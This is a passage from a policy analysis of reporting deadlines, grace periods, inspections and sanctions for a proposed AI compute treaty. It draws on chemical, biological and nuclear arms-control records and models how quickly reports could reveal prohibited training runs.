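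States are more often on time with declarations of planned activities than with those of past activities. For 2025, 95% of the declarations of planned activities at Schedule 2 and 3 plants arrived on time. Only 39 states had such plants to declare, and many of those states have large chemical industries and experienced officials, so the high rate doesn't show that planned activities are easier to report.

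### Why they are late

The OPCW mostly describes administrative problems. Some governments have difficulty working out which activities they must declare, collecting the data from companies or preparing the forms. States traditionally send classified declarations by diplomatic pouch, which can also cause delays, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026). The OPCW has offered a secure electronic system since 2014, but 30 of the 72 declarations it had received by 21 April 2026 came some other way.

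A compute treaty could have governments file reports electronically from the start instead of by diplomatic pouch, and data centre operators already keep digital records. Identifying what to declare might be harder, at least at first, because a government would have to find every company with more than 16 H100-equivalents.

War is another possible reason. Iran filed early in 2024 and 2025 but is not on the list of states that met the 2026 deadline, which came a month after American and Israeli strikes began. Its officials may have had more urgent work, or the government may not have wanted to describe its chemical plants during a bombing campaign. Ukraine, also at war, met the deadline in all three years.

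The Biological Weapons Convention has a yearly exchange of information about laboratories, vaccine plants and related activities, but many members send nothing. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 returns in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 101 by mid-August 2025. The treaty has 189 members, so about 40% did not take part even in 2024, the best of those years. The report suggests that states may be unsure what the exchange achieves. It also notes that simpler forms might attract more returns but make each one less useful.

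BWC confidence-building returns are due by 15 April, but the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* tells states that a late return is much better than none, which is sensible advice for an exchange meant to build confidence. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, points to doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate. So many members file nothing that a missing return reveals very little about any one of them. A compute treaty should therefore make its reports compulsory.

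There seems to be no public official figure for the share of reports that reach the IAEA on time. The agency's detailed yearly report is restricted, and its board normally releases only the main findings and a summary. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019) lists the effectiveness of national accounting systems among the areas of difficulty. The IAEA still receives some declarations on paper, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Planners of a compute treaty would benefit if the agency published how many monthly reports arrive within the 30-day deadline, because a monthly schedule is much closer to what they need than a yearly one.

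### What a late report proves

Suppose that 2% of states are violating a treaty, and that 20% of honest states and 60% of violators miss a given deadline. Out of 1,000 reports, 20 would be due from violators, and 12 of those would be late. The other 980 would be due from honest states, and 196 of those would be late. Violators would therefore account for 12 of the 208 late reports:

chance of a violation, given a late report = 12 ÷ (12 + 196) = 5.8%

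A late report raises the probability that a state is cheating from 2% to about 6%, and an on-time report lowers it to about 1%. Lateness is evidence of cheating, but about 94% of states that report late are not cheating.

The 20% figure for honest states is close to the record under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the 60% figure for violators is only an assumption and may be far too high. A government that knows a late report will attract attention can file a false one on time. Russia met the chemical weapons deadline in 2024, 2025 and 2026, yet the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) accuses it of total disregard for the convention and holds it responsible for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison. If only 10% of violators were late, a late report would slightly lower the probability that a state is a violator,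 to 1%.

Repeated lateness is also weaker evidence than it looks. Three late reports in a row would raise the suspicion from 2% to 36% if each were independent of the last, but an understaffed office will probably be late every year for the same reason. Denmark, Ireland and Singapore are missing from the OPCW's lists of punctual states for three years running, and there is no public sign that any of them makes chemical weapons. A change of habit may be more informative, such as a missed deadline by a state that had always filed early.

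Shorter deadlines make late reports even weaker evidence of a violation. Suppose that giving states 10 days instead of 30 raised the share of late reports to 40% for honest states and 70% for violators. A late report would then raise the probability that a state is violating the treaty to only 3.4%. More frequent reporting also produces more late reports to follow up and more false alarms over discrepancies.

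Some apparent gaps in reporting are only a matter of timing. Syria must report to the OPCW every month on the destruction of its chemical weapons. In April 2026 the OPCW (2026) noted that it had not yet received the report for the current period. That report was dated 24 April, nine days after the period ended. In May the OPCW (2026) made the same remark about the next report. Syria's monthly reports and the OPCW's monthly notes were out of step, so the notes alone could make Syria look as if it was always behind. A compute treaty should therefore set a clear due date for each report and record it as missing only after that date.

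### Extra time and provisional figures

A grace period gives states a few extra days to file before a late report has consequences. The OPCW's filing dates for 2024 show how many late states different grace periods would have excused. The last column starts from the same 2% suspicion and assumes that 60% of violators would still not have filed when the grace period ended.

| Grace period | States still missing, out of 90 | Suspicion of a state still missing |
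|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 5% |
| 7 days | 15 | 7% |
| 30 days | 11 | 9% |
| 60 days | 7 | 14% |

Waiting removes many false alarms, but even after 60 days most states with missing reports would probably be honest. That is also too long a wait for a compute treaty. With a 90-day reporting interval and a 30-day lag, even a 30-day grace period would lengthen the worst-case delay from 120 days to 150. A week seems a reasonable limit for the grace period, and planners should count it as part of the lag, because some states will treat the end of the grace period as the real deadline.

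Provisional figures would avoid most of the delay. A state that has not finished checking its companies' returns could send its best estimate on the due date and a final figure within, say, 30 days. Nuclear accounting already works this way. For the biological weapons exchange, Japan has promoted a similar approach in which states first send only the forms they have data for. Other states would get a figure they could check immediately, and honest governments would have no excuse for sending nothing by the due date.

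A violator could abuse the rule by reporting too few chips and correcting the figure a month later. Suppose a state declares 20,000 H100s at a site and then raises the figure to 20,400. The extra 400 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Inspectors should therefore treat a large correction like an unreported transfer and ask when the chips arrived. They should also track whether a state's corrections go up or down. Honest errors should go both ways. If they were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of six upward corrections in a row would be one in 64.

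The OPCW's practice of accepting part of a declaration as on time would be risky in a compute treaty. A state could send its list of small sites on time and withhold the list of large ones. Each part of a compute declaration needs its own deadline, with the parts that cover the most chips due first.

### Queries and automatic inspections

When a state misses a deadline, sending a query takes almost no effort and is a way to start finding out why. A plant may have closed, an official may have left, or the state may have something to hide. The OPCW reminds all members of the deadline in January, and in 2025 it contacted eight states that had declared activities the year before but had not filed. In a compute treaty, software could send the query the day after a missed deadline, listing the sites in the last register and asking for current figures for the largest.

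Discrepancies may prompt more queries than late reports do. In 2025 the OPCW sent notes about discrepancies through its electronic system to 44 states, about twice the number that filed late. Those who check compute declarations would also need time to deal with errors in reports that arrived on time.

States could also explain delays in advance. The OPCW asks members to do this, but few do. Only Denmark gave warning before the 2025 deadline, though 21 states missed it. In 2026, Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore did so, and all three then missed the deadline. A compute treaty could encourage such warnings by granting the one-week grace period only to states that ask for it before the deadline. A violator could ask too, so the treaty should limit each state to perhaps one extension a year.

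If a state misses a reporting date and doesn't answer a query, that could automatically trigger an inspection. This makes most sense as a deterrent, because a violator that expects an inspection if it stays silent has a reason to file on time, even if it files a false report that inspectors can test. An automatic rule also spares governments from accusing a powerful state, as do the triggers based on monitoring data that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose.

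The number of extra visits depends on how many honest operators report late. With 500 data centres reporting every quarter and 20% of reports late, inspectors would make 400 extra visits a year. A week's grace would cut this to about 290 if late reports arrived as quickly as late chemical declarations do. Inspectors could visit every late site with more than 10,000 chips and a random sample of the smaller ones. They might also combine these visits with routine ones, so that a late report would change the date of a visit rather than add one.

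### Taking away benefits

Penalties are easier to defend when they follow a refusal rather than a delay. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare facilities linked to chemical attacks and any weapons it still held. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the convention's members suspended its right to vote and hold office in the organisation. Libnanews' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the council adopted a decision on restoring Syria's rights. By then a new government had replaced the one that refused. The members had shown their disapproval, but more than three years of suspension did not persuade the old government to make a full declaration.

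The IAEA has a milder sanction, which is to stop giving assurances about a state's nuclear material. Under an old standard agreement for countries with little nuclear material, a state does not have to send an initial report. Thirteen states still had this agreement in force in June 2025, and the IAEA says it can no longer draw a conclusion about whether their nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Six others had given up the old terms in the previous year, but progress has been slow, since the agency's board approved the replacement text in 2005.

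Access to new chips would matter more to most governments than a vote or a favourable report. The technical body in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could suspend the presumption of approval for chip sales to a state whose register was more than two weeks late, and restore it the day the register arrived. If a state's capacity would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, a 30-day stop would leave it with about 7% less than planned. That loss is large enough to concern a minister but not ruinous. The threat would be weaker against a country that makes its own chips, unless the rule also covered domestic deliveries.

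These responses work best in sequence. The verification body might send a query on the first day, inspect large sites after a week and cut off new chips after two weeks. Cutting off chips first would punish many honest states for slow paperwork. A state that sends an incomplete report with an explanation should still get a query, but should keep receiving new chips while it answers.

### When a state stops reporting altogether

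New START's data exchange ended because of a political decision. President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. Inspections had been on hold since the pandemic began in 2020. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons, but it stopped sending the six-monthly inventory and the notices that updated it. The United States withheld its own inventory in March, and from 1 June it also withheld most notices, including those on the locations of missiles and launchers. It described these steps as reversible countermeasures.

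Both governments could still count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. But they lost the official warhead totals, which satellites cannot check, and the serial numbers and dates that let them follow individual weapons. The United States probably lost more information about locations, because Russia keeps many of its missiles on mobile launchers. In its report on compliance in 2024, the State Department said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout the year.

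The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor to restore the exchange. A separate 1988 agreement requires the two countries to announce long-range missile launches in advance, but these notices do not reveal how many weapons a country has. Both countries said in 2023 that they would continue to observe that agreement.

Old missile data can stay useful for years because countries build and retire missiles slowly. A chip register would go out of date much faster. If a state's computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, a three-year-old total would be only about 6% of its current capacity.

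Withholding data from a state that has stopped reporting puts some pressure on it, but in a treaty between two countries, both end up knowing less. With an international verification body, the other states could keep sending their reports to the body while it withheld information from the suspended state. The other states could still check one another, and the suspended state would lose what it had been learning about them.

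The treaty should also set out in advance how other states will respond to a suspension. The American countermeasures of 1 June came 100 days after Putin's announcement. A 117-day training run started on the day of the announcement would have been nearly finished by then. A state that announces a suspension gives a much clearer warning than one that files late, so inspectors should ask to visit its largest sites that week. If it refuses, other governments should begin their response without waiting for the next missed report.

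## Three schedules tested against three violations

Suppose negotiators must choose one of three reporting schedules, each covering both chip holdings and chip use. Under schedule A, states report once a year and deliver each report 90 days after its reference date. Under B they report every 90 days with a 30-day lag, and under C every 14 days with a 7-day lag. If a violation starts just after a reference date, other states first read about it after 455 days under A, 120 days under B and 21 days under C.

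The schedules are illustrative, but each resembles a real proposal. Scher and colleagues sketch an early stage, before any limits on training, in which the United States and China would exchange confidential disclosures once a year about their most consequential AI systems and the locations and capacities of data centres. Their full draft treaty has a 90-day register. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies make disclosures every two weeks.

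Each schedule faces three violations, all of them training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume:

- A company uses 100,000 H100-equivalents at a declared site and finishes in 11.7 days.
- A company moves 10,000 chips out of a declared site, trains elsewhere and finishes in 117 days.
- A state trains at a hidden site that it has never declared.

### If the reports are accurate

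The first comparison assumes that governments report accurately on every declared site, as they might if a company were breaking the rules without their knowledge. The table shows when the first report of a well-timed violation would arrive, relative to the end of the run.

| Schedule | 100,000 chips at a declared site | 10,000 chips removed from a declared site | Hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (yearly, 90-day lag) | 443 days late | 338 days late | No warning |
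| B (every 90 days, 30-day lag) | 108 days late | 3 days late | No warning |
| C (every 14 days, 7-day lag) | 9 days late | 96 days early | No warning |

Schedule B's report arrives three days after the run ends. Cutting the lag from 30 days to 26 would bring the report forward to the day before the run ends, which is still too late for anyone to act on it.

The figure for removed chips under A is too favorable, because a company could return the chips on day 118 and the register for day 365 would then be accurate and show nothing missing. Only the report on use could reveal the absence, through a shortfall of about 28 million chip-hours. B avoids this problem because its reference date on day 90 falls while the chips are away.

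If a careless company removed 10,000 chips on a random day, the chance of a report arriving before the run ended would be 7% under A, 97% under B and 100% under C. For the 100,000-chip run, the chance under C would be one in three, and any such report would arrive with less than five days of the run left.

The schedules also differ in the largest group of chips they can cover. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes longer than A's worst-case delay only if the violator uses fewer than about 2,570 chips. The limit is 9,750 for B and 55,700 for C. If governments also need 14 days to assess a report and 30 to respond, these limits fall to about 2,350, 7,150 and 18,000. C's limit falls the most because its delay is so short that assessment and response make up most of the total.

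### If the reports are false

A government that ordered a violation could keep listing the 10,000 missing chips at their old site, or record the 100,000-chip run as serving customers. No schedule would then give warning by itself, so inspectors would have to find the discrepancy.

Frequent reports do make the lie harder to keep up. While the 10,000 chips are away, schedule C has eight reference dates, B has one and A may have none. Under C, the government would have to falsify eight registers and keep them consistent with deliveries and electricity use.

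Inspectors also need a recent figure to compare with their count. Suppose they visit a site that declared 50,000 chips and find 40,000. Under A, the operator could claim to have sold the others at any time in the past year. Under C, the claimed sale would have to fall within the past three weeks. If random monthly visits each had an 80% chance of exposing the missing chips, the chance of exposing them by day 87 would be 90%. It would fall to 69% if the operator's excuse worked half the time.

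Companies may lie to their own governments too. Dean and Larsen list deception by executives and conspiracies that a company's leaders don't know about. They also worry that staff could stretch the categories without outright lying. They would have companies publish the figures through a channel that punishes misreporting, starting with the safety framework published under California's SB 53 and moving to something with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect that a chief executive and board who feared signing a false statement would check their company more carefully. This would make a government's reports more accurate when a company has acted alone, but it would do little against a violation that the government supports.

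### What each schedule gives away

The table assumes that computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, so older totals understate current capacity. In the fourth column, a lawful 90-day training run counts as secret if it ends before any report covering part of it arrives.

| Schedule | Error in the newest total on arrival | Error just before the next report | Lawful 90-day runs still secret when they end | Reports a year |
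|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% too low | 68% too low | All | 1 |
| B | 7% too low | 26% too low | One in three | 4 |
| C | 2% too low | 5% too low | None | 26 |

Moving from schedule B to schedule C reveals fairly little extra about national chip totals, since a rival could already adjust B's figures for expected growth. It reveals much more about the timing of training runs. Under C, a competitor who saw the reports would learn of a 90-day run at least 69 days before it ended.

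More frequent reports also disclose more detail in total if each report contains a fixed amount. Dean and Larsen's sample of 30 projects per report would produce 780 descriptions a year under schedule C and 30 under schedule A. These descriptions should be less sensitive than one might expect from their number, because the sample excludes capabilities research. Negotiators could also reduce the sample size if they shortened the reporting interval.

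A compromise in which states report to the verification body on schedule C and the reports are published on schedule A would not work under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Each government would get the other's fortnightly figures almost as soon as the body did. States that want both early warning and secrecy would have to change that rule or send the body less information.

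### Adding notices, commitments and inspections

Change notices help most with the removed chips. If a company gave 14 days' notice of the move, as the draft treaty requires, other states would learn of it 131 days before the run could end. That holds under all three schedules, so for this violation schedule A with notices gives earlier warning than schedule C without them. A violator would probably send no notice, but moving the chips without notice is itself a violation, so inspectors who found 10,000 chips missing would no longer have to investigate a claim that they had been sold.

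Transfer notices don't help with the 100,000-chip run, because no chips move. The draft treaty's equivalent for chip use is to require approval before each run, backed by continuous monitoring in case an operator ignores that requirement. No realistic reporting interval can replace these measures. Even weekly reports with a two-day lag would leave less than three days before the run ended.

Commitments are most useful for detecting chips that leave and return between reference dates. If operators commit to their logs every evening, the verification body can ask where the chips were on any past day. As long as operators keep honest logs, this would largely fix schedule A's failure to detect such absences. It gives early warning only if inspectors open some of the logs promptly.

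Random inspections are the main protection against false reports, and they are much better at detecting the removed chips than the 100,000-chip run. If each visit had a 20% chance of recognising the prohibited run, monthly visits would catch it 7.5% of the time, and inspectors would have to visit about once a day to have a 90% chance of catching it.

None of these additions would directly reveal a hidden site, but the site's chips have to come from somewhere. If they come from a declared site or a new shipment, the state must evade the notices and the register. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, which would make that evasion riskier. Suppose a state has declared a million chips and 10,000 of them are secretly elsewhere. Inspectors who asked to see about 300 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that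 was missing.

Chips that left the official supply chain before the treaty began are a much harder problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough to finish the run in 11.7 days, if someone could gather them in one place and power them. The researchers would send staff to the major data centres on the first day of the agreement to stop more chips from disappearing.

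If a tip or satellite image points to a hidden site, the draft treaty allows a challenge inspection. The state must give access within 24 hours of the call, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. That is fast enough for most training runs. But the treaty's council must first approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Letting inspections go ahead unless the whole council voted to stop them would remove that veto. The draft also limits each state to receiving 20 such inspections a year, so the council would have to save them for the best leads.

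A violator might also combine methods, such as by doing 6 × 10^25 FLOP on removed chips and the same amount under a false label at a declared site. Each part would be below a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but together they would exceed it. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, for example setting the threshold for each type of check at half the overall limit.

### Changing the assumptions

The results for the removed chips depend heavily on how fast the violator can work. The table compares when the first report arrives, plus any assessment time, with when the run ends.

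| Assumption | Run ends on day | Warning under B | Warning under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 117 | 3 days late | 96 days early |
| Ten times the chips | 11.7 | 108 days late | 9 days late |
| Limit of 10^25 FLOP | 11.7 | 108 days late | 9 days late |
| 14 days for assessment | 117 | 17 days late | 82 days early |
| All three changes | 1.2 | 133 days late | 34 days late |
| Original case at a quarter of the speed | 468 | 348 days early | 447 days early |

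Schedule A's report would arrive late in every row except the last, where it would arrive 13 days early. That row assumes the slower chip speeds typical of some real training runs, and planners shouldn't count on speeds that slow.

Using ten times as many chips shortens the run as much as lowering the limit tenfold, but the two create different problems for inspectors. Removing 100,000 chips would cut a site's power use by roughly 100 megawatts, which is hard to disguise. With a lower limit of 10^25 FLOP, the violator could take only 1,000 chips and finish the run in 117 days. Under C, inspectors would still learn of the loss 96 days before the run ended if the register was accurate. If it was false, they would have to find a much smaller gap.

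Both changes are plausible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade, which amounts to a tenfold increase every 20 months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, planners would have to lower the limit tenfold in about two years to keep the same protection.

Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another advance of that size would shorten the 117-day run to 16 days for the same capability. Under Schedule C, the report would then arrive five days after the run ended instead of 96 days before.

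The choice of limit can matter more than the choice of schedule. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that prohibit training above a fixed number of FLOP, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27. On 10,000 chips, a run reaches the lowest limit in 28 hours, so even schedule C is far too slow. Reaching the highest limit takes 3.2 years, so schedule A would give almost two years' warning. A negotiator who considers quarterly reporting adequate may therefore be assuming a higher limit than one who considers it useless.

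Two weeks for assessment seems reasonable, though meeting that deadline would require discipline. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. That leaves nine days for analysts to spot the problem and for the council to decide what to do.

If the evidence is still ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from questions to a focused investigation, then to more intrusive checks and a temporary pause of the chips. A pause is especially valuable because it stops the run while officials deliberate. Officials have to know where the chips are to pause them, so this works at a declared site but not for 10,000 chips at an unknown location.

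Suppose governments need another 30 days to act after the assessment. Under C, they could stop the removed chips on day 65, with 56% of the planned training complete. If C revealed too much, they could instead use a 30-day interval with a 14-day lag and act on day 88, with 75% complete. Under B, they would act on day 164, long after the model was finished.

### A checklist for negotiators and reviewers

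1. Which training run should the reports catch? Choose the FLOP limit and the largest group of chips a violator could use, then calculate the completion time at fast but realistic speeds.
2. Do the interval, lag, assessment and response add up to less than that time? If they don't, rely on prior approval and continuous monitoring for warning, and use the reports as records.
3. Could chips leave and return between two reference dates? If so, shorten the interval or add surprise dates.
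4. Must owners give notice before moving chips, and does a missing notice count as a violation by itself?
5. Can operators change their logs after they learn that inspectors are coming?
6. Who receives each report, when, and to whom must they pass it on?
7. Can the suspected state block an inspection of a site that it never declared?
8. Could a violator stay below every individual threshold and still exceed the overall limit?
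9. Who will repeat these calculations, and when? Once a year is a sensible minimum, with an immediate review after any large advance in algorithms.
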